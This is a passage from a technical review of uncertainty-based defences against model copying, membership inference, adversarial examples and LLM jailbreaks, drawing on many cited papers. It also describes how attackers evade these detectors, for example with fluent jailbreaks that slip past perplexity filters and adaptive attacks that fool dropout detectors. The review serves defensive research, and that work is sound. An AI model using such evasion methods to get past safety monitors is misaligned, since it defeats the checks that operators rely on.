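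The method reduced the copy's accuracy from 87% to 41% against a data-free attack on CIFAR-10 that used probabilities, and from 85% to 71% against one that used only labels. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.9% to 95.5%, because averaging three models is more accurate than using one. These attacks used generated images, so they don't test the situation that motivates the method. Cheng and colleagues also ran KnockoffNets with data similar to the training set, and report improvements of more than 5% over other defences in many cases.

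D-ADD did much better against the same two types of data-free attack, keeping the copies' accuracy near chance, but it was tested on a different network. An owner who can identify accounts and expects unfamiliar queries has good reason to prefer it. MISLEADER offers some protection when neither condition holds, but a copy with 71% accuracy may still be useful to an attacker.

### Queries that teach the most

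An attacker with familiar images can also choose which ones to send. Zhao and colleagues note that attackers use earlier answers to design more informative queries, so they need fewer of them. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) points out that choosing queries is the same problem as active learning, in which a learner picks the examples whose labels would help most.

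To see the benefit in one dimension, suppose every input is a point on a line, with one label to the left of the boundary and another to the right. Locating the boundary to within 0.1% of the line takes on the order of 1,000 random queries, but only about ten with the binary search described earlier. Far from the boundary, the attacker can already predict the label, so querying there reveals nothing new.

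For more complicated models, Chandrasekaran and colleagues used the attacker's own copy to choose the queries. The attacker generates many random points, finds the one closest to the copy's decision boundary, sends only that one to the target model, and retrains the copy on the answer. Testing points on the copy uses no queries to the target. On kernel support vector machines, an older type of classifier that can have curved boundaries, this improved on an earlier attack by a factor of 5 to 224. Simple linear classifiers were even easier to copy. Most took about 900 queries, which cost $0.09 at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction.

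The confidence of the owner's model reveals these queries only when the copy's boundary is close to the owner's. On the earlier line between a cat and a bird, the owner's boundary was at k = 0.6 and the logit margin was 9.6 − 16k. If the copy puts the boundary at 0.40, the attacker queries that point, where the owner's model has a confidence of 0.96, which looks normal. Confidence falls to 0.69 when the copy's boundary reaches 0.55, and to 0.54 when it reaches 0.59. The signal grows stronger as the copy improves, so an alarm may come after the attacker has learned most of the boundary. With many classes and features, the copy will get some parts of the boundary right long before others, so the low-confidence queries should start earlier.

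An aleatoric signal is most useful here against an attacker who picks the most ambiguous images from a familiar collection. Unfamiliarity detectors miss this attacker because the images have typical features and sampled networks may well agree that they are ambiguous, but the networks' confidence is still low. None of the defence tests above included such an attacker, so the size of this benefit is unknown. Customers also send ambiguous images, so the owner would have to look for accounts that send far more of them than usual.

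Perturbing the answers a model is uncertain about would at least make active learning less useful to an attacker. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that flipping labels at random, with the same small probability for every query, raised the cost of copying a linear classifier only to $3.65. Defences that change the answer depending on the query held up better against active learning, but attackers could still get around one of them by returning to passive learning, which needs more queries. Such defences delay copying and make it more expensive, but the owner may have to give up some accuracy to strengthen these effects.

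The same reasoning casts doubt on part of the evidence for Adaptive Misinformation. Kariyappa and Qureshi found low confidence on queries from Jacobian-based augmentation and took this as a sign that the queries were out-of-distribution. But the augmentation changes genuine images to raise the copy's loss, which tends to push them towards a decision boundary. The low confidence may be due to closeness to the boundary as much as to unfamiliarity, and confidence alone can't distinguish the two.

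### Membership inference

A membership query may be an ordinary record sent only once, so the model's owner has no series of probing queries to detect. For such queries, *low* uncertainty is the sign of risk.

The likelihood-ratio attack exploits a model's overconfidence on its training records. To test whether a record was used in training, the attacker trains many pairs of models, one with the record in its training data and one without. The attacker then compares how confident the two groups are in the correct label and checks which group the owner's model resembles.

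Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, analyse what limits this attack. For a given level of calibration, more uncertainty of either kind spreads the model's probabilities more evenly, so members and non-members look more alike. Epistemic uncertainty also hinders the attacker because models trained on different samples vary more when training data are scarce, which makes the attacker's own models a poorer guide to the owner's. Small datasets still aren't safe, since they also encourage overfitting, which worsens the overconfidence.

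Forough and Haddadi (2025), in *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense*, use the entropy of the prediction to decide how much noise each answer needs. Their method, DynaNoise, gives each query q a sensitivity score

R(q) = 1 − H(p)/log k

where k is the number of classes. The score is 0 for a completely even prediction and 1 for a certain one. The owner adds Gaussian noise with variance σ₀²(1 + λR(q)) to the logits, then divides them by a temperature T above 1 before the softmax. Confident answers therefore get the most noise. The entropy comes from a single network, so it is again a proxy for aleatoric uncertainty.

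On CIFAR-10, the likelihood-ratio attack was correct about membership 61.0% of the time without the defence and 53.4% with it, where 50% is chance. The model's accuracy fell only from 78.8% to 78.1%. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the attack's success rate fell only slightly, from 57.2% to 56.0%.

The defence reduced the accuracy of a simpler attack, which guesses "member" whenever confidence exceeds 0.9, from 61.2% to 50.1% on CIFAR-10. This drop overstates the protection. Raising the temperature lowers confidence for every query, so few answers may still exceed 0.9, and an attacker who guesses "non-member" nearly every time is right about half the time. Lowering the threshold might restore much of the attack's success. In Forough and Haddadi's comparison of settings, temperature had a clear effect, while λ, which controls how much the noise depends on entropy, made little difference,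 so the adaptive part of the defence may contribute little.

DynaNoise also conflicts with the defences against copying. Adaptive Misinformation falsifies uncertain answers and leaves confident ones unchanged, while DynaNoise adds the most noise to confident answers. If an owner used both, customers could rely on few of the probabilities they received.

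## Uncertainty signals in language models

The classifiers described so far choose from a fixed list of classes. A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary before each choice. The model's owner can calculate the entropy of these probabilities with the same formula as for a classifier, but several tokens can be right at once, so entropy can be high even when the model is not uncertain about the answer.

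High entropy is weak evidence of an attack because ordinary questions can also produce it. If a user asks for a cat name and the model splits its probability equally among eight opening tokens, the entropy is 3 bits, even though the question is clear and the model has the knowledge to answer it. Even a factual answer can open with "Paris", "The" or "It" and mean the same thing. This problem largely did not affect ADDMU's tests, which used text classifiers with only a few labels.

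Some attacks on language models still change words in a question until the model answers wrongly. Others are jailbreaks, in which the attacker seeks content that the model's safety training should make it refuse, or prompt injections, in which the attacker's text overrides the developer's instructions. A jailbroken model may write its harmful answer with complete confidence.

### Perplexity, entropy and stated certainty

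Perplexity measures how surprising the user's text is to a language model. For a prompt of n tokens x₁, …, xₙ it is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ ln P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

A prompt's perplexity is 10 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.1. Perplexity uses only the prompt's tokens, so it does not depend on the answer. Typing errors and rare languages raise it. It is closer to a score for out-of-distribution inputs than to a measure of aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty.

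The entropy of the answer formally counts as aleatoric because it comes from a single network. In practice, it mixes uncertainty from the choice of wording, ambiguity in the question, and gaps in the model's knowledge.

The third signal is the model's own statement of how certain it is, usually after the model has been trained on which of its answers were right. The stated certainty falls when the model lacks knowledge, so it is the closest of the three to an epistemic measure. But ambiguous questions also lead to wrong answers, so it estimates total uncertainty.

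### Prompt perplexity and fluent attacks

Perplexity filters worked against early automated jailbreaks because those contained gibberish, but they do much worse against jailbreaks written in ordinary prose. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested a perplexity filter on 100 mostly fluent jailbreak prompts with six open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. The filter detected none of the prompts at any of five thresholds.

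Some attacks have even lower perplexity than honest prompts. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports that perplexity had an AUC of about 0.5 against one group of handwritten jailbreaks and below 0.03 against an attack with a fixed format. Flagging unusually *low* perplexity could catch the fixed-format attack, but it would miss gibberish attacks.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, chose honest prompts whose perplexity matched that of fluent attacks, which left perplexity with an AUC between 0.46 and 0.51. Their detector instead follows the entropy of the model's next-token prediction as it reads the prompt. The baseline comes from the system prompt, the owner's fixed instructions at the start of every request. If m is the median entropy over those instructions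 and s a robust measure of its spread, then each user token with entropy Hₜ updates a running sum:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + (Hₜ − m)/s)

The detector raises an alarm when W passes a threshold. Twenty consecutive tokens, each half a unit above the baseline, raise W to 10, whereas tokens that alternate between one unit above and one unit below never raise it past 1.

Across six older open models, the entropy-based detector had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.91, compared with 0.77 to 0.91 for the best detector based on the perplexity of short stretches of text. Adding up small deviations mattered more to this improvement than the choice of uncertainty signal. On LLaMA-2-7B, a running sum of each token's surprisal, the quantity used to calculate perplexity, reached an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for entropy.

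Alshaalan and Rodrigues also used the score to decide which prompts to send to LLaMA Guard, a separate safety model that takes about half a second per prompt. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2% were attacks, this avoided 42% of the calls to the first version of LLaMA Guard. The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, was 0.82, compared with 0.81 when the guard checked every prompt. This is a sensible use for an imperfect signal because a false alarm only delays an honest user briefly.

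### Confidence in the first token

Chen and colleagues noticed that models were often less confident in the first token of their answer to a jailbreak than to an honest prompt. How well this signal detected jailbreaks depended heavily on the model and the attack. Its AUC was 0.98 for one attack on Llama2-13B but 0.05 for another on Vicuna-13B, which was nearly always more confident under that attack than on honest prompts. These figures already include temperature scaling.

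Chen and colleagues improve detection by adding a short instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant.", before the user's text. The instruction raises the model's confidence more on honest prompts than on jailbreaks. They attribute this to jailbreaks drawing the model's attention away from the instruction. With the instruction, the AUC on Vicuna-13B rose from 0.05 to 0.94, and across six models and four groups of attacks it ranged from 0.75 to 0.99. The detector needs no extra forward pass, and answering a set of honest prompts took 396 seconds with it and 394 without. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related detector that uses the probabilities of the first few output tokens.

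Harmless questions can also produce low confidence in the first token. *The First Token Knows* (2026) uses this confidence to predict which short factual answers are wrong, and finds that it works at least as well as comparing the meanings of several sampled answers, with about one-eleventh of the compute for generation. A customer's question about an obscure fact could therefore be flagged as a jailbreak. The signal may also be of little use for models that reason before they answer, since their first token begins the reasoning.

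Semantic entropy measures a model's uncertainty while ignoring differences in wording. The owner samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy over the groups, so "Paris" and "It is Paris" count as one answer. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) reports an experiment by an automated research system in which this measure failed to detect jailbreaks effectively. The system then investigated whether near-identical answers caused the failure. That explanation is plausible because a model that always complies in the same way has a semantic entropy of zero, as does one that always refuses.

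### A hybrid of three defences

In *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined entropy, stated certainty and a third method that does not measure uncertainty. They built all three on Llama 3 8B and attacked the model with misspellings and synonyms.

The first part refuses a question when the entropy of the first answer token exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 1.62 for FEVER, which involves judging whether claims are true; 1.84 for HotpotQA, which requires several steps of reasoning; and 2.04 for CSQA and 1.94 for SIQA, which both test common sense.

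For the second part, Abouzaid and colleagues had the original model answer every training question. They added "I am sure" to the examples it got right and "I am unsure" to those it got wrong, then trained a model on the result. This model answers a question and then a follow-up about whether it is sure. Its certainty is

c = p(sure) / (p(sure) + p(unsure))

Probabilities of 0.06 for "sure" and 0.02 for "unsure" give a certainty of 0.75. The training labels are imperfect, because a lucky guess counts as "sure".

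The third part alters the model's internal representations and never refuses. If the rows of X are the internal vectors for the tokens of an input, and v₁ is the direction in which they are largest overall, the method removes that direction:

X ← X − (Xv₁)v₁ᵀ

The aim is to stop a few dominant directions, which an attacker might exploit, from controlling the answer. A small neural network, called a router, then selects which of the three parts' outputs to use, based on 31 features of the input and of the parts.

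The table gives results for FEVER and then CSQA. Accuracy covers only the questions that the model answered.

| Defence | Accuracy, clean | Refusals, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Refusals, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8% / 68.1% | none | 24.5% / 48.0% | none |
| Entropy threshold | 59.8% / 78.5% | not reported | 58.1% / 62.9% | 56.4% / 36.9% |
| Stated certainty | 64.5% / 75.1% | not reported | 63.5% / 68.6% | 43.0% / 34.3% |
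| Altered representations | 81.7% / 78.6% | none | 76.3% / 70.5% | none |
| Router | 95.1% / 89.4% | 14.1% / 0.1% | 89.4% / 87.2% | 81.1% / 86.5% |

The router's lead on clean questions comes partly from refusing hard ones. On FEVER, it answered 85.9% of clean questions and got 95.1% of those right, so it answered 81.7% of all clean questions correctly, the same as altered representations alone. On HotpotQA, it refused 22% of clean questions and answered 69% of the full set correctly, against 79% for altered representations alone. On CSQA and SIQA, it refused almost nothing, so refusals don't explain its gain of about 11 percentage points.

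Under attack, the router mostly refuses to answer. It answered only 12% of attacked CSQA questions correctly and fewer than 2% incorrectly, while using altered representations alone gave 71% correct and 29% incorrect answers. Which is better depends on whether a wrong answer is worse than none. The paper reports an attack success rate of 14.5% on CSQA, which is close to the share of questions the router answered, correctly or not.

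Entropy looks like a weak signal by itself. The attacks raised average entropy by 0.12 to 0.55, but larger rises did not correspond to larger drops in accuracy. One attack that mixes misspellings with synonyms raised entropy by 0.30 and cut the undefended model's accuracy on FEVER to 2%, while a pure synonym attack raised it by 0.55 and cut accuracy to 35%. To judge the entropy threshold or stated certainty, an owner would need to know how often each leads to refusals of clean queries, but the results list those rates only as "TBC".

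### Thresholds that depend on the dataset

A general assistant receives a mix of fact checks, riddles and requests for cat names, with no dataset labels. The thresholds for FEVER and CSQA differ by 0.42, about as much as a synonym attack raises entropy. With a single threshold for both, an ordinary CSQA question could look like an attacked FEVER claim. The cat-naming question has an entropy of 3 bits (2.08 nats), so a filter using any of the four thresholds would refuse it.

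Abouzaid and colleagues started from the average entropy in each dataset and then tuned the thresholds on validation data. With a threshold near the average for ordinary questions, the system would refuse a large share of them, which makes the missing refusal rates a more serious problem.

The router does not solve the problem, because five of its features record which dataset a question comes from. Another feature measures how much an attack changed the input's meaning. A live service could not compute this feature because it would not have the original input. If the tests used the feature as described, it gave the router direct evidence of an attack, which might help explain why the router refused 97% of attacked SIQA questions but only 0.3% of clean ones.

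Abouzaid and colleagues also tested the router on 80 aerospace questions and 2,364 climate science questions, having trained it on neither subject. Attacks succeeded 33% of the time on aerospace and 26% on climate science, compared with 66% and 79% without a defence. They again do not report clean refusal rates, which matter most on unfamiliar subjects.

The thresholds vary even more for jailbreaks and prompt injections. They are 4.60 for SafeGuard, a collection of prompt injections, and 2.50 and 0.67 for the jailbreak collections AdvBench and DAN. A prompt with an entropy of 3 would pass under the first threshold and fail under the other two, so the owner would have to know the kind of attack before choosing a threshold to detect it. The router refused 97% of the prompts in AdvBench and 86% of those in DAN, but both collections contain only hostile prompts, so a model that refused everything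 would score 100%.

### Entropy trends inside the network

One way to avoid a fixed threshold is to measure how entropy changes within a prompt. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, converted the internal state at eight layers into next-token probabilities and computed the entropy at each token of the prompt. They compared harmful requests with ordinary ones but did not check whether the harmful requests would have worked.

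Average entropy was an inconsistent signal, with an AUC of 0.67 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.89 on Qwen3-8B and 0.62 on Gemma-7b in one comparison. The trend in entropy along the prompt was more consistent. A rank correlation between entropy and position in the prompt had an AUC of about 0.8 on all three models, and a count of how often entropy moved in the direction typical of harmful prompts from one token to the next had an average AUC of 0.94 on Llama and Qwen. These results came from about two-thirds of the way through the network. Entropy tended to fall along harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen but rise in Gemma, so the owner has to learn the direction for each model.

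The signal no longer separated harmful prompts from ordinary ones when the two were similar in style. The AUC of the token-to-token count fell to 0.35 on Llama and Qwen and 0.44 on Gemma, worse than chance. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is built, not whether its content is harmful. A novelist's question about poisons could therefore produce the same signal as an attacker's. The researchers also decline to call the signal epistemic, because wording, prompt length and calibration all affect it.

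### TERM

*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the entropy of a model's attention with a baseline for the same prompt and uses the difference to adjust the model while it writes. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the current one. *TERM* scales its entropy from 0, when all the weight falls on one token, to 1, when the weight is spread evenly. This entropy is neither aleatoric nor epistemic uncertainty, because it does not measure doubt about the answer.

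The method, whose name is short for "Target-free Entropy-guided Residual Modulation", first records the average attention entropy over the end of the prompt. At each step of the answer, it subtracts this baseline and a small margin from the current value. It scales the result by its recent size and converts it into an activation ηₜ between 0 and 1. A running average smooths the activations:

Cₜ = ρCₜ₋₁ + (1 − ρ)ηₜ

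A brief rise in entropy therefore has little effect, while a lasting one builds up. At one chosen layer, TERM then multiplies the change that the layer makes to the model's recent internal states by

ωₜ = 1 − βCₜ, but never less than −1

With β = 2, a C of 0.25 halves the layer's contribution, and a C of 0.75 halves it and reverses its sign. TERM never blocks a prompt outright, but the model may still generate a refusal.

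Dang and colleagues tested seven kinds of jailbreak and measured over-refusal on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects. The table gives the share of jailbreaks that failed, then the share of harmless prompts the model refused. AdaSteer was the strongest of seven competing defences.

| Model | No defence | AdaSteer | TERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38.1% / 5.6% | 91.9% / 2.1% | 97.0% / 1.4% |
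| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% / 5.0% | 91.7% / 8.9% | 98.4% / 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.3% / 13.7% | 85.9% / 7.2% | 89.3% / 6.8% |

With TERM, all three models refused fewer harmless prompts than without a defence, which a simple push towards refusal would not achieve. In LLaMA, internal states moved towards refusal for harmful prompts and away from it for harmless ones. With TERM, the model ran at 94% of its undefended speed.

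The gains were less consistent on other models. The share of failed jailbreaks rose from 45% to 87% on Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 67% to 68% on Qwen3-8B. On Qwen3-14B it rose from 73% to 79%, while over-refusal rose from 2.9% to 7.4%.

Without the baseline, TERM still stopped 94% of jailbreaks on LLaMA but refused 78% of harmless prompts. Removing the running average had a similar effect, with 83% of harmless prompts refused. Raw attention entropy was therefore almost useless for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, and most of TERM's ability to do so came from comparing entropy with each prompt's own starting point. All the variants tested used attention entropy as the input, so another internal signal with the same baseline might work as well.

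Dang and colleagues searched for suitable layers by measuring how well attention entropy separated harmful requests from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The best layers separated them almost perfectly, but harmful requests and mathematics problems differ in many ways besides harm. The over-refusal tests are more convincing because their harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. The entropy trends of Nikolenko and colleagues failed in this case.

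## How attackers who know the signal get around it

An attacker who knows that the owner flags uncertain queries can look for inputs on which the model is confidently wrong. High confidence keeps predictive entropy low, and mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy, so it stays low too. Suppose the owner of a two-class model flags every query with more than 0.05 bits of mutual information. Any input on which the averaged model has a confidence above 0.995 will pass, however the owner samples the networks. With a lower threshold, an input would need higher confidence to be sure of passing, but the owner would also flag more queries from honest users.

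### Confident examples and uncertain searches

Attackers can end up with an adversarial example on which the model is confident, but they find it harder to keep the search for that example away from regions where the model is uncertain. How much harder depends on what the interface returns.

On the earlier line between a cat and a bird, the logit margin was 9.6 − 16k and the decision boundary was at k = 0.6. An attacker who sees exact scores could query k = 0.1 and k = 0.3, where the confidence is 0.9997 and 0.992. Those scores give margins of 8.0 and 4.8, and a straight line through them reaches zero at k = 0.6, so the attacker finds the boundary without sending an uncertain query. Real networks are less regular, so this would take more queries, but the attacker could still see from the scores when confidence is falling. Rounding the scores to two decimals would hide most of this information,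 since the two scores would become 1.00 and 0.99.

With labels alone, both queries return "cat", as would any point between them. So the attacker has to approach the boundary using queries on which the model is uncertain, as in the earlier binary search. Once past the boundary, the attacker can continue until the model is confident in the wrong label. Yin and colleagues' far-boundary texts showed that this can take few extra queries, but an attacker without scores has to guess how far to go.

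An attacker with a copy of the model can make an adversarial example on it without searching through the interface. Most of the tests below used finished examples made with full access to the network, so they show what a well-informed attacker can achieve, but not how much uncertainty the owner would have seen during a search through the interface.

### Dropout uncertainty against an informed attacker

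In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers and got past all of them. The dropout-variance detector of Feinman and colleagues held up best. With 30 passes per image, it caught 75% of attacked images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker didn't know about it.

The detector still caught 60% of the images from the researchers' first adaptive attack. They worked out why and designed a second attack that fooled both the classifier and the detector 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first, the defence would have looked fairly strong.

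Evading the detector required larger changes to the images. On MNIST, the average overall change rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to what people can notice. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but people still couldn't see it. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 1.1 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by about 2%. Zimmer and colleagues allowed more than twice that in their tests of the low-confidence trigger, so the need for larger changes wouldn't have stopped an attacker working under their limit.

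The changes had to be larger because the image must fool nearly every network that dropout can produce. Carlini and Wagner found this about as hard as fooling a network the attacker has never seen. Images made on one MNIST network therefore also fooled another, trained on different data, 90% of the time, or 98% when the changes were 15% larger. An attacker who has only a copy of the owner's model might get similar results if the copy is good.

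In a later test on CIFAR-10, the density score that Feinman and colleagues paired with dropout failed even against attackers who didn't know about it. The attacked image had a higher density than the original in 80% of cases, whereas Feinman and colleagues had found that density fell on 92% of images under the same type of attack. The two teams used different networks, which might explain the disagreement, but the later result is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples always lie away from the training data.

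### Better sampling of networks

Dropout is a rough way to sample networks, so more careful Bayesian methods might give a signal that is harder to fool. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) tested four methods. One was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which researchers regard as the gold standard but can use only on networks with up to a few hundred thousand parameters. They used predictive entropy as the detection score, after finding no advantage in the epistemic part alone.

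Each test mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images. The detector rejected the most uncertain images first, and the researchers averaged the model's accuracy on the rest over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the model gets every clean image right and every attacked image wrong, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection scores 50%, and a detector that rejects the clean images first scores 12.5%.

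| Dataset and sampling method | One-step attack | Iterative attack on the label | Iterative attack on the label and the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| MNIST, dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| MNIST, function-space variational inference | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10, function-space variational inference | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

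On CIFAR-10, the attacker hardly needed to know about the detector to evade it. An attack aimed only at changing the label already made the model more certain of the attacked images than of the clean ones, so rejecting the most uncertain queries would have rejected legitimate users first. The defence looks much better against the one-step attack, partly because that attack is weak. It left 26% to 44% of CIFAR-10 images correctly classified, which raises the score whatever the detector does.

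Feng and colleagues conclude that every method failed. This slightly overstates the MNIST result for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which stayed above 50%, but that method also fell below 50% on a clothing dataset. The paper didn't test ensembles of separately trained networks, which had done far better than dropout in the speech-recognition experiment.

They also found several errors in the code behind Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs experiment. For example, the code cropped the noisy comparison images wrongly and applied the softmax twice. The errors led the model to accept the noisy images and reject both clean and attacked ones, which made detection look better than it was. After they corrected the code, detection was no better than random, and mutual information had no advantage over entropy. The AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 for mutual information against iterative attacks are therefore not good evidence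 that epistemic uncertainty detects adversarial examples. The re-examination did not cover the experiment with blended digits.

Attackers can also make unfamiliar inputs look familiar. The CIFAR-10 models could normally distinguish photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, scoring 78% to 81% on a similar test. After small changes to the photographs, the scores fell to about 15%, and the models rejected the genuine CIFAR-10 images first. This could weaken defences against model copying, which often rely on the attacker's surrogate images looking unfamiliar. The test assumed full access, which an attacker who is still building a copy lacks, but the attacker could perhaps use the unfinished copy to make the changes.

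### Dirichlet networks

Networks that output a Dirichlet distribution have the same weakness. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) tested four such designs in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*. Their main score was the Dirichlet's differential entropy, which is closer to an epistemic measure than an aleatoric one because it rises as the distribution over class probabilities spreads out.

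Kopetzki and colleagues report the area under the precision–recall curve, a different measure from AUC. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, random guessing gives about 50%, and the lowest possible value is about 31%. On CIFAR-10, the four designs scored between 48% and 63% against the smallest changes and between 31% and 43% against the largest. Detection got worse as the changes grew, whereas it should have become easier if larger changes pushed images further from the training data. The larger changes instead made the models more certain, although the attacks were designed only to change the predicted label.

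One design, PostNet, did much better on a dataset of numerical measurements, scoring 99% against the largest changes. PostNet estimates how densely the training data surround an input, which is easier for such data than for images. The epistemic signal may therefore be more useful for models that use tabular data than these image results suggest.

### Changing the confidence and keeping the label

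An attacker can also spoil the uncertainty estimate without causing any new mistakes. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes small changes to images that lower the model's confidence where it is right and raise it where it is wrong, while leaving every predicted label the same. At the strongest setting, about 20% of the most confident predictions of EfficientNet, an ImageNet classifier, were wrong.

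The attack worked on a single network's confidence, on ensembles and on Monte Carlo dropout. It needs only the target's predicted labels, because the attacker can use other networks to work out how to change each image. The changes can be smaller than for an adversarial example, since the image doesn't have to cross the decision boundary. The main obstacle is needing the true label of every image, which makes a large attack laborious.

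Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that approves the applicants its model is most confident about. By manipulating the model's confidence, an attacker could steer loans to people who will default, and a lender who monitored only the model's accuracy would not notice. This kind of attack is also a problem for a detector that uses a confidence threshold, because moving an input across the threshold may take less effort than changing its label.

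Attackers can also benefit from raising uncertainty. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* that this can overwhelm whoever handles the uncertain cases. If the owner sends flagged queries to reviewers who spend a minute on each, 480 deliberately ambiguous queries would occupy one reviewer for an eight-hour day and cost the attacker about five cents at the earlier price of $0.0001 per prediction.

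### Falling uncertainty in CLIP

CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions of the possible classes, so it can handle classes it was not specifically trained on. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) attacked CLIP on 16 image datasets, changing each pixel by at most one step on the 255-step brightness scale. Three strong attacks each reduced accuracy on most datasets while lowering the entropy of the predictions.

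Their remedy treats CLIP's outputs as a Dirichlet distribution. If s꜀ is the similarity between the image and the description of class c, which lies between −1 and 1, then

α꜀ = exp((s꜀ + 1)/0.07)

They then retrain the part of CLIP that reads images, using attacked images and the loss

cross-entropy + λ · KL(Dir(α_attacked) ‖ Dir(α_clean))

The cross-entropy term falls as the model gives the right label a higher probability. The other term is zero when the attacked image produces the same α's as its clean version, and therefore the same balance between classes and the same total evidence.

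| Average over 16 datasets | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.5% | 0.5% |
| Retrained with cross-entropy only | 43.8% | 28.7% |
| Best competing method | 49.9% | 30.5% |
| Retrained with both terms | 54.2% | 30.6% |

Most of the protection comes from retraining on attacked images, and the added term mainly preserves accuracy on clean images. The paper reports the original model's accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, as 0.5% in one place and 5.6% in another, but the gain is at least 25 points either way. On satellite photographs, the method's accuracy under attack was only 2.3%, compared with 11.4% for retraining with cross-entropy alone. Lu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's predictions on clean satellite photographs are too unreliable to be worth preserving.

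The paper's charts show that retraining largely stops the attacks from suppressing uncertainty. This helps customers judge when to doubt an answer, but it doesn't necessarily help the owner detect attacks. The training rewards equal uncertainty on the clean and attacked versions of an image, so if it succeeded completely, a detector based on uncertainty couldn't tell them apart.

Kopetzki and colleagues discuss whether a model should become uncertain when someone tampers with an input or classify the input correctly despite the tampering. They prefer correct classification, provided the changes don't alter what the image means to a person.

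### Sturdier uncertainty from adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training also makes uncertainty harder to manipulate. Ledda and colleagues explain why with a two-class model and unlimited training data. Let z be the true probability of one class and β the amount by which an attacker can shift the model's probability. After adversarial training, the best output is

q = z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the model outputs 0.74 instead of 0.9, and its entropy is 0.83 bits instead of 0.47. An attacker who wants the model to look certain must therefore lower the entropy further. Adversarial training also makes it harder to raise the uncertainty, because it keeps more inputs from reaching the decision boundary.

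They then tested 23 adversarially trained image classifiers. For each image they measured the gap between the highest and lowest entropy that an attack could produce, which they treat as a range of aleatoric uncertainty. The average gap on CIFAR-10 was between 0.34 and 0.92, leaving out one model on which the attacks may not have worked properly. On ImageNet it was between 1.35 and 2.27. If the entropies use natural logarithms, the largest possible gap is 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 6.9 on ImageNet, so attackers could still move the estimates a fair amount.

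Ledda and colleagues also tested whether six of the CIFAR-10 models could detect images of classes missing from their training data after an attacker altered the images to make the models look certain. In five models, the AUC fell from between 0.82 and 0.84 to between 0.64 and 0.68. In the sixth, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, well below chance, so adversarial training doesn't guarantee a usable signal. The tests didn't include networks without adversarial training. For that comparison, they rely on their earlier work, in which small changes could make unfamiliar inputs look more certain than any ordinary input. They left epistemic uncertainty for later work because the available adversarially trained models are single networks.

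For Dirichlet networks, Kopetzki and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy under attack but did not improve attack detection in any of the four designs. These findings are compatible because an uncertainty estimate that an attacker can't move much may also fail to rise during an attack. A model's owner would therefore use adversarial training mainly to make attacks fail. Adversarial training also raises entropy on legitimate queries, so a threshold chosen for a network trained without it would flag too many of them.

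### Averaging out random answers

Several defences answer uncertain queries with random noise. If the owner draws fresh noise each time, an attacker can send the same query n times and average the answers, which divides the standard deviation of the noise by √n.

Suppose a change to an image lowers the true margin by Δ, and each answer carries noise with standard deviation σ. To compare the two images with a 1% chance of error, the attacker has to query each one about

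n = 2(2.33σ/Δ)²

times. In the earlier example, where Δ was 0.04 and σ was 0.03, about six repeats of each query reduce the chance of error from 17% to 1%, but a budget of 1,000 queries then covers only about 160 different images. If the change lowers the margin by 0.004 instead of 0.04, the attacker needs about 600 repeats, and the same budget doesn't even cover one comparison.

A decision-based attacker can repeat each query and take the majority label. If noise flips 25% of the labels, nine queries per input bring the error rate of the vote below 5%. If it flips 45%, reaching the same error rate takes about 270 queries. The PopSkipJump attack uses queries more efficiently than a simple vote.

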